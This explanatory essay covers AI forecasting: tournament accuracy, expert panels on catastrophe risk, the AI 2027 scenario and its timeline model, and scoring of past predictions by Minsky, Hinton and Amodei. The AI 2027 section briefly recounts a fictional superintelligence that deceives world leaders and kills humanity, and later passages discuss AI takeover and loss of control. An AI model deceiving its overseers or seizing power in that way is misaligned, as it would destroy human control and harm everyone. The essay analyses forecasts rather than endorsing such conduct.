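By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

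Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing will change or to extend the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to narrowly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

Both groups most clearly underestimated progress in AI. Experts had given AI a 21, 25 and 44 percent chance of achieving the results it did on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, respectively. Superforecasters had given 9, 7 and 20 percent. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so their AI forecasts did not reflect a general reluctance to expect change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts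 $3.50. Superforecasters were further off than experts on AI but closer on hydrogen, which helps explain why the groups finished level.

The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6 percent.

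The usual measure for such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. For the Olympiad question,

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

a guess of 50 percent: (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25

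A forecast of 50 percent would have been far more accurate on this question than either group's. A single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. On average, the superforecasters had given the four AI results a 9.7 percent chance and the experts 24.6 percent. But the four results are not independent, because the same rapid progress in language models led to all of them.

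The Brier score can't do much to settle the argument about extinction, because no one would be left to score the forecasts if humanity died out, and both groups will score well if it survives. If humanity survives AI until 2100, the experts' 3 percent forecast will score 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent will score 0.00001, where 0 is perfect.

The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants did not share a particular view of the long-term danger. These results do not confirm the apparent support for the skeptics from 2023, when the institute found that people who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. For now, Sarma and colleagues write, the field "lacks resolved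 forecasts for calibration."

### The 421 forecasters of 2025

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, scored 421 people's predictions about 2025. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

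On technical benchmarks their median forecasts were mostly good:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
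| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

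OpenAI's danger ratings for its own models provided a more direct test of forecasts about AI danger. The median forecaster put the chance of a higher rating that year at 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than guessing 50 percent each time. The weapons forecast raised the average, as many respondents had doubted that a model could give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

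People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Neither this one year of forecasts nor the tournament's first three years gave any reason to trust one group more than the other about the coming decades.

### From capability to danger

If forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, it is natural to suspect that they also underestimated how dangerous it would be. In the tournament, less worried participants often argued that progress would slow down. Take that reason away and their estimates should go up. The difficulty is that the danger depends on two quantities:

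risk ≈ chance that very capable AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

Olympiad medals and test scores are evidence about how soon highly capable AI will arrive. They provide little evidence about the risk of catastrophe, which depends on whether such AI would try to do harm or help people do it, and whether anyone could stop it. A forecaster could accept that AI is ten years ahead of schedule and still think that companies will control it.

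A questionnaire after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much the disagreement depends on whether people expect advanced AI to arrive. The superforecasters who answered had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent. When told to assume that AI able to replace human labor arrives by 2070, they put the chance of extinction at 1 percent. The AI experts went from 2 to 6 percent. The second question did not specify AI as the cause, so the true increases may be smaller. The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled but was still below the experts' original 2 percent, so most of the disagreement must come from what people think advanced AI would do.

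In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about solving problems in laboratory experiments.

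Most participants expected AI to pass that test after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had passed it by April 2025, within months of their answers. Taken literally, the experts' estimates implied that the risk was five times as high as they had believed.

That reading may be too literal. Someone who expects AI to pass a test in the 2030s probably imagines a system that is also much better at everything else. If a model passes years early, the test may have been easier than it looked. The experts also thought precautions could remove most of the added risk. In a related scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, they put the risk at 1.25 percent, or 0.4 percent if companies protected their models against misuse and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

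In a later exercise, forecasters made the opposite mistake. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. The median forecast was that 27 percent of those with AI would complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2 percent did, slightly fewer than in the group without it. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 16 percent, while the virologists predicted 40 percent.

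After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak, nine raised it, and the rest kept it the same. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and most respondents expected later models to help more.

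### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now questions the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first report on the project, covers computer scientists, economists and other specialists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The panel started with 339 experts and is due to run for three years. The institute can compare each person's answers over time, so it can distinguish a change in opinion from a change in who responded, which is harder with ordinary surveys.

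The newest results on risk come from a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes. The institute again defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and asked about two versions of the near future. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert's estimates of an AI catastrophe were:

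| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk this century by five. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both said this was because governments and society would have less time to adapt. Panelists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before the death toll got so high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that rapid progress would also have large benefits, including an extra ten years of life expectancy.

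The rapid scenario implies an annual risk of about 0.2 percent until 2050 and about 0.1 percent after that. Christiano's September estimate implies 4 percent in the first year and nearly 6 percent in each of the next two. His estimate includes takeovers that leave most people alive, which the panel would not count as a catastrophe. The experts may doubt that AI will take over, or they may think it would have little reason to kill 800 million people, but their answers do not show which.

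They were much more concerned about smaller disasters. The median expert put the chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62 percent, compared with 70 percent for the median superforecaster and 35 percent for the public. If such an event happens, both expert groups gave it a 50 percent chance of happening by 2035 and a 25 percent chance by 2031. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly 31 percent by 2035 and 16 percent by 2031. The death threshold is close to the one in California's law, but the damage threshold is a hundred times as high. Panelists most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires an AI with goals of its own.

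Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The June order against Anthropic, issued two days after the survey closed, did not count because both models were already on the market. The limited release of GPT-5.6 came closer to qualifying, but OpenAI's agreement to it was officially voluntary.

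Combining the slow and rapid scenarios into one overall risk requires knowing how likely each is, and the panel's published figure for that was misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked experts what share of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030. But someone certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as someone who saw a 23 percent chance of a unanimous vote for "rapid". After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and the accompanying article, *Introducing LEAP*.

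The panel's dates for advanced AI are later than those of most people who warn about it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey round from April and May, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey uses the term for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as they do. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Because these dates assume that it happens, the experts' figures imply a chance by 2050 that is nearer 40 percent than 50.

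In 2022, the superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive 14 years later than the experts did. The definitions and many of the participants have changed since then, but the same panelists have also revised their forecasts during the project. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, both groups raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts.

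AI is still progressing faster than some of these forecasts predicted. Panelists predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

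## Scenarios and models that put dates on advanced AI

The panelists had to predict the length of task that AI could complete, which is also an input to the AI Futures Project's timeline model, probably the best known of its kind. A model's forecast still relies on guesses, but readers can replace a guess they disagree with and see how far the date moves.

### The AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, became known for "What 2026 Looks Like," a year-by-year story of AI's future that he wrote in 2021, mostly from intuition. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares it to a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years, though the blog's author, Scott Alexander, is not a neutral judge because he helped write the sequel, AI 2027. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the 2021 post. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, where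 his colleagues include the superforecaster Eli Lifland.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the story, unreliable AI agents appear in 2025, AI takes over much of the company's coding in 2026, and by March 2027 it codes better than any human. AI then does the research as well, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings. In one, recounted in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the race continues and a superintelligence that has deceived world leaders kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centers. In the other, more hopeful ending, developers slow down.

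AI 2027 is named for the year its authors considered most likely, the mode of their forecasts. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AI an even chance of arriving, were later. For AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. For example, a forecaster might give such AI a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, with the other 45 percent spread thinly over later years. The mode is then 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is 30 percent.

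### From task length to a date

METR times human experts on more than a hundred software tasks and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It uses the results to measure an agent's "80 percent time horizon", the task length at which the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts by extending this trend until it reaches a level that counts as an automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than its coding AI. If the horizon is now H₀, the required horizon is H, and the horizon doubles every d months, then

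months needed = d × log₂(H / H₀)

Mythos Preview's horizon was 3.1 hours in April 2026. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 645-fold, which takes 9.3 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the automated coder arrives 37 months later, in May 2029.

Nobody knows what horizon is really required. Kokotajlo has wondered whether one month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. The same calculation gives these dates:

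| Required horizon | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | Early 2028 | Late 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2030 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | Late 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| 100 working years (200,000 hours) | 16.0 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2033 |

If the doubling time is four months, making the required horizon 1,200 times as long delays the date by less than three and a half years. A mistake in the doubling time affects the date more directly, since a 10 percent longer doubling time makes the whole wait 10 percent longer.

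The shape of the curve matters even more. The authors expect that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, which would make the horizon infinite. A constant doubling time never produces an infinite horizon, so they prefer a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 40 months in total. Reaching a one-year horizon takes 25 months, instead of 37 with a constant four-month doubling time.

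In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that switching to a constant doubling time moved his forecast for an automated coder back five years, to 2034. Using the faster four-month doubling time of recent models brought the forecast forward to 2030. The choice between these curves depended mostly on theory, because they can look much alike until the horizon gets very long.

The full model also allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, which would delay the date, and for AI's help with research, which would bring it forward. The project runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and each author then adjusts the results by judgment. In December 2025, Lifland estimated a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would not arrive before 2085.

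### After the automated coder

A company whose AI does all the coding still needs someone with research taste, the skill of deciding which experiments are worth running. The forecast's next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which has the taste of the best human researcher and makes the company's human researchers unnecessary. From then on AI improves itself, and how fast it improves depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. Better taste shortens the doublings, but new ideas also become harder to find, which lengthens them.

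In the model behind AI 2027, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first took six months, ten doublings would take 19 months. In the median case of the December model, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling take 20 percent longer than the last, so ten would take 13 years with the same six-month start. The full model is faster because it also includes growth in computing power. In 38 percent of the simulations, taste alone is enough to make the doublings speed up. Kokotajlo trusts this part of the model less than the part about coding, but it matters at least as much for safety because it largely determines whether governments would have months or years to react once AI took over the research.

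### Later dates in December 2025

The December model put the median date for full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had. With Lifland's settings, the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would help researchers less before it could do all the coding. A bug in the old model had exaggerated this help, and the model had also left out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised estimates of other quantities each added about a year. The authors acknowledged that these corrections changed their views more than new evidence about AI did.

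In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for superintelligence, or the end of the world, from 2027 to 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the errors in these reports. Reporters compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the date the new model gave with every setting at its median. They also attributed that date to Kokotajlo, although the project's website had calculated it from Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts had actually moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035.

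Ekko Noticias, in *Un experto en IA predijo que la IA acabaría con la humanidad*, told readers that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, repeated the jump from 2027 to 2034 in October, months after Kokotajlo's dates had started moving earlier again. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had read too much into an earlier revision, concluding in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* in November 2025 that human-level AI was not coming in Trump's second term. Kokotajlo had said only "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though."

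Over a longer period, Kokotajlo's forecasts have been fairly stable. The project estimates that his median was 2070 in 2018, but from November 2020 to January 2026 it was always between 2027 and 2030. He therefore expected a shorter wait as the years passed, unlike someone who always expects advanced AI in ten years.

### How the 2025 predictions turned out

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity it had predicted, it compared the actual pace of change with the pace in the scenario. It estimated that overall progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

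The predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon scored 1.04 when compared with a typical path from the authors' 2025 model, and 0.66 when compared with a graph they had published that contained an error.

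The overall score also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 percent.

In the scenario, superintelligence develops between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives a range of 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

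They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule, though some were easy and they did the grading themselves. One clear miss was the leading company's advantage over its American rivals, which they had put at three to nine months and now put at two months at most.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent score mostly reflects things such as benchmark results and data center construction. Uplift, the authors' term for the factor by which AI speeds up the work, was only 17 percent of the prediction. The objection is serious because uplift drives the whole feedback loop in the scenario. One of the scenario's authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which does not answer the point about uplift. AI Futures Project told a reader surprised by the low uplift score that it was arguably too harsh. It explained that the authors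 had set their starting figure too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. They thought uplift had grown substantially during 2025 but that nobody could measure it well.

### Earlier dates in 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's horizon was growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the required horizon from three years to one because one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. By the formula above, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

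The August update added two more ways to date the automated coder, one based on revenue and the other on uplift. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume for the second method that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help, so subtracting 1 leaves only the improvement. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the improvement doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20:

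5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25 = 21 months

That points to May 2028. But the current uplift is very uncertain. METR's study of programmers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, which is probably too high. With all else the same, starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from 4 gives fall 2027.

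Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave roughly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the settings for all three, and the authors admit they may have subconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views.

METR's November report on Anthropic changed their forecasts much more. After 11 weeks at the company, METR's researchers estimated that the combined test score of Anthropic's models had risen about 29 points a year since October 2025, 1.9 times the earlier rate of 15. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that ratio, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR guessed that AI now accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed, which would mean AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise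 be (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's acceleration of research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusions.

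The medians for each milestone have moved as follows:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

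The forecast shifted by up to three years within three months, which shows how heavily it depends on one report about one company. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version, saying that it could help competitors. The removed evidence includes METR's reasons for concluding that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

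### Test scores and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear goals that a computer can check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the tasks AI can complete there are much shorter than the trend implies. The length of the tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

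Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also finds that the time horizon depends on the kind of work. Compared with METR's tasks, the horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and a half to a third as long on randomly chosen tasks at AI companies. If the gap between METR's tasks and the company tasks stays constant, it matters little to the forecast, because a factor of three is only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the recent pace. If the gap keeps growing, as Naam believes it will, the horizon for ordinary work has a longer doubling time, which could delay the automated coder by years. Redwood saw no rapid growth in the gap when it wrote, and more months of data from inside the companies would help show whether it is growing.

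### Computing power and institutions

Some critics doubt that large numbers of AIs doing research could speed up progress much, because experiments need computing power and chips take time to make. Astral Codex Ten summarizes the original answer to this objection, which was that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently. About half of AI's progress since 2020 came from better algorithms, so speeding up algorithmic progress tenfold would make overall progress about five times as fast with no extra chips.

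The authors have since accepted part of the objection. The December model treats computing power for experiments as a limit on research, and the August version adds the time needed to train a new model before anyone can benefit from a better algorithm. Both changes slow progress in the model. But the model leaves out AI's potential to design and manufacture chips, and Lifland thinks including this would make the later stages faster.

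Malcolm Murray, a risk management expert who worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, told the Guardian that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like AI 2027 to happen. He also expects the "enormous inertia" of the real world to delay social change. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan likewise expect the pace of change to depend on people and organizations. Inertia is a better argument against a rapid transformation of hospitals or courts than against automated research at an AI company, which can change its methods on its own. AI companies could therefore build the automated coder on schedule while most workplaces had barely changed.

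### Where the catastrophe comes from

All the model's milestones concern what AI can do. The model does not represent what an AI system would try to do or whether people could stop it, so it could never have produced a date for humanity's destruction. Antena 3, relaying the Guardian, reported that the new forecast no longer included such a date.

The deaths in AI 2027 come from the story, which needed further assumptions about the AI's goals, the companies' choices and the government's response. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the authors tried to write what they thought most likely on the large questions, including whether the AI would be misaligned, but also had to invent details. He recalls giving the particular goals they chose for the AI a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. A story with five steps, each 70 percent likely given the ones before it,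 has only a 17 percent chance of happening as written. Catastrophe could still be likely, since a different series of events could also lead to one.

Someone who accepts the November forecast still has to estimate the chance of disaster separately. Suppose the chance that AI able to do all white-collar work exists before 2028 is 50 percent, the middle of the forecast's range. A reader who thinks such AI has a 2 percent chance of causing catastrophe then gets a total risk of 1 percent, and one who thinks the chance is 50 percent gets 25 percent. Lifland is much closer to the second reader. He wrote in November that he was "very worried that humanity might no longer be in control" of its future within three to 12 months. Christiano, whose estimates do include the chance of losing control, cited the same METR report, so his alarm and the project's new dates are not independent evidence.

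Since August the project has also assumed in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as technically possible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, 2027 could end without a superhuman AI researcher and the forecast would remain untested.

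## Predictions whose dates have passed

The AI Futures Project could grade its predictions for 2025 because they specified quantities and dates. Most public predictions about AI are less specific, and people often misquote them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, studied old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, few came with probabilities, and most lacked a simple baseline for comparison.

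### A rule for scoring

A fair score needs four things:

1. **The exact words**, from a transcript or recording and not from a headline.
2. **A deadline.** If the speaker gave a range, the deadline is the end of it. An event that happens later still counts as a miss.
3. **An event that someone else can check.** An AI system's ability to help with an attack is a different event from the attack.
4. **Any condition attached.** If the condition did not hold, the prediction gets no score.

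Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 29 people whose dated claims about AI failed, 12 of them from the past decade. Because the list includes only failures, it can show how predictions go wrong but not how often.

### Minsky's three to eight years

The best-known failed prediction may be a misquotation. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The prediction was unconditional, and no such machine had appeared by the 1978 deadline.

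The prediction failed, but it is unclear whether Minsky made it. He denied having said it and later called the quotation "made up." Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI predictions to their sources, gives good reasons to believe him. Darrach, who reported the quotation, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described watching the robot Shakey roam the corridors. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said the team was changing computers at the time and never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

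Better-documented predictions from the period also failed. In 1957 Herbert Simon, another AI pioneer, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. He was about 30 years too early. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would bring about an explosive advance in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take ten years.

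The field as a whole was more cautious. In the 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, 27 percent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. The 50 years ended in 2022, so the 42 percent, the largest group, were right.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At the 2016 Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The podcast Data Skeptic quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, though "it might be ten years." That put the deadline at 2021, or 2026 by his longer estimate.

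The economist Gans, who was in the audience, separates the prediction that AI would take over reading scans from the advice to stop training radiologists. The advice was plainly wrong. In 2025 American programs offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48 percent more than in 2015. The prediction failed too, though less completely. Most radiology models detect one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work. Diagnosis also takes only about a third of a radiologist's time.

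Hinton explained his mistake in June 2026 in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He had not foreseen that cheaper readings would lead hospitals to do more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. He says he was "way early" but still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. According to Digital Watch, he has elsewhere said he was off by about a factor of three, which would turn five years into 15 and move the date to about 2031.

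In 2025 Hinton said that he had meant only image analysis, as AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports. This doesn't change how the prediction is scored, because a forecaster can't revise a prediction after its deadline. The original recording matters because accounts of the event differ. Hinton remembers "just a lecture at a hospital," but Gans places him on stage with Bengio and the computer scientist Rich Sutton, and links to a video.

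Opponents of AI regulation cite Hinton's error about radiologists, as Townhall (2026) did in September. The error is relevant to his warnings about catastrophe mainly because he misjudged matters outside his field: what radiologists do and how hospitals respond to lower costs. Forecasts of catastrophe such as his also depend on how institutions respond.

### Ninety percent of the code

At a public event on 10 March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of the code "in three to six months" and "may" be writing essentially all of it in 12 months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The deadline for the first prediction was 10 September 2025. The second is nearly impossible to score because of the word "may." Fortune (2026) later gave the window for the first as six to nine months, which would have extended the deadline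 to December 2025.

Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tried a generous reading that covered only code merged into a shared codebase at Anthropic. About a month after the deadline, Redwood estimated that AI wrote roughly half of this code, and about 90 percent on a minority of teams, so Amodei missed the deadline even on this reading. He had said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "on many teams."

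The share has risen since, but the figures measure different things. In January, Fortune (2026) reported an informal estimate for Anthropic by Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding tool. *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) relays the company's own figure from June. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers Google and a survey by the software company Sonar. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools.

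| Whose code | What the figure covers | Date | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Redwood's estimate) | Merged code | October 2025 | About 50% |
| Sonar's respondents | Code AI wrote or significantly assisted | 2025 | 42% |
| Anthropic (Cherny) | Code across the company | January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" |
| Most other businesses (Fortune) | All code | January 2026 | 20% to 40% |
| Google | New code, approved by engineers | April 2026 | 75% |
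| Anthropic (company figure) | New merged production code | June 2026 | Over 80% |
| JetBrains' respondents | New code | 2026 | 47% |

Anthropic's share can hardly have fallen between January and June, so the two figures must differ because people counted differently. A year after the deadline, AI's share across the whole industry was still about half. At the leading companies, Amodei's prediction was off by months, a far smaller error than the decades-long misses of the 1950s and 1960s.

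The prediction is also a weaker indicator of automation than it seems. Redwood guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90 percent of their code would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That figure grew rapidly but was still far below Claude's share of the code.

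### Forecasts of harm

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, submitted to the US Senate in July 2023, Amodei (2023) said that AI could already supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge needed for a biological attack, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to supply the rest, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place." Many more people would then have the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack, though he did not predict that anyone would do so.

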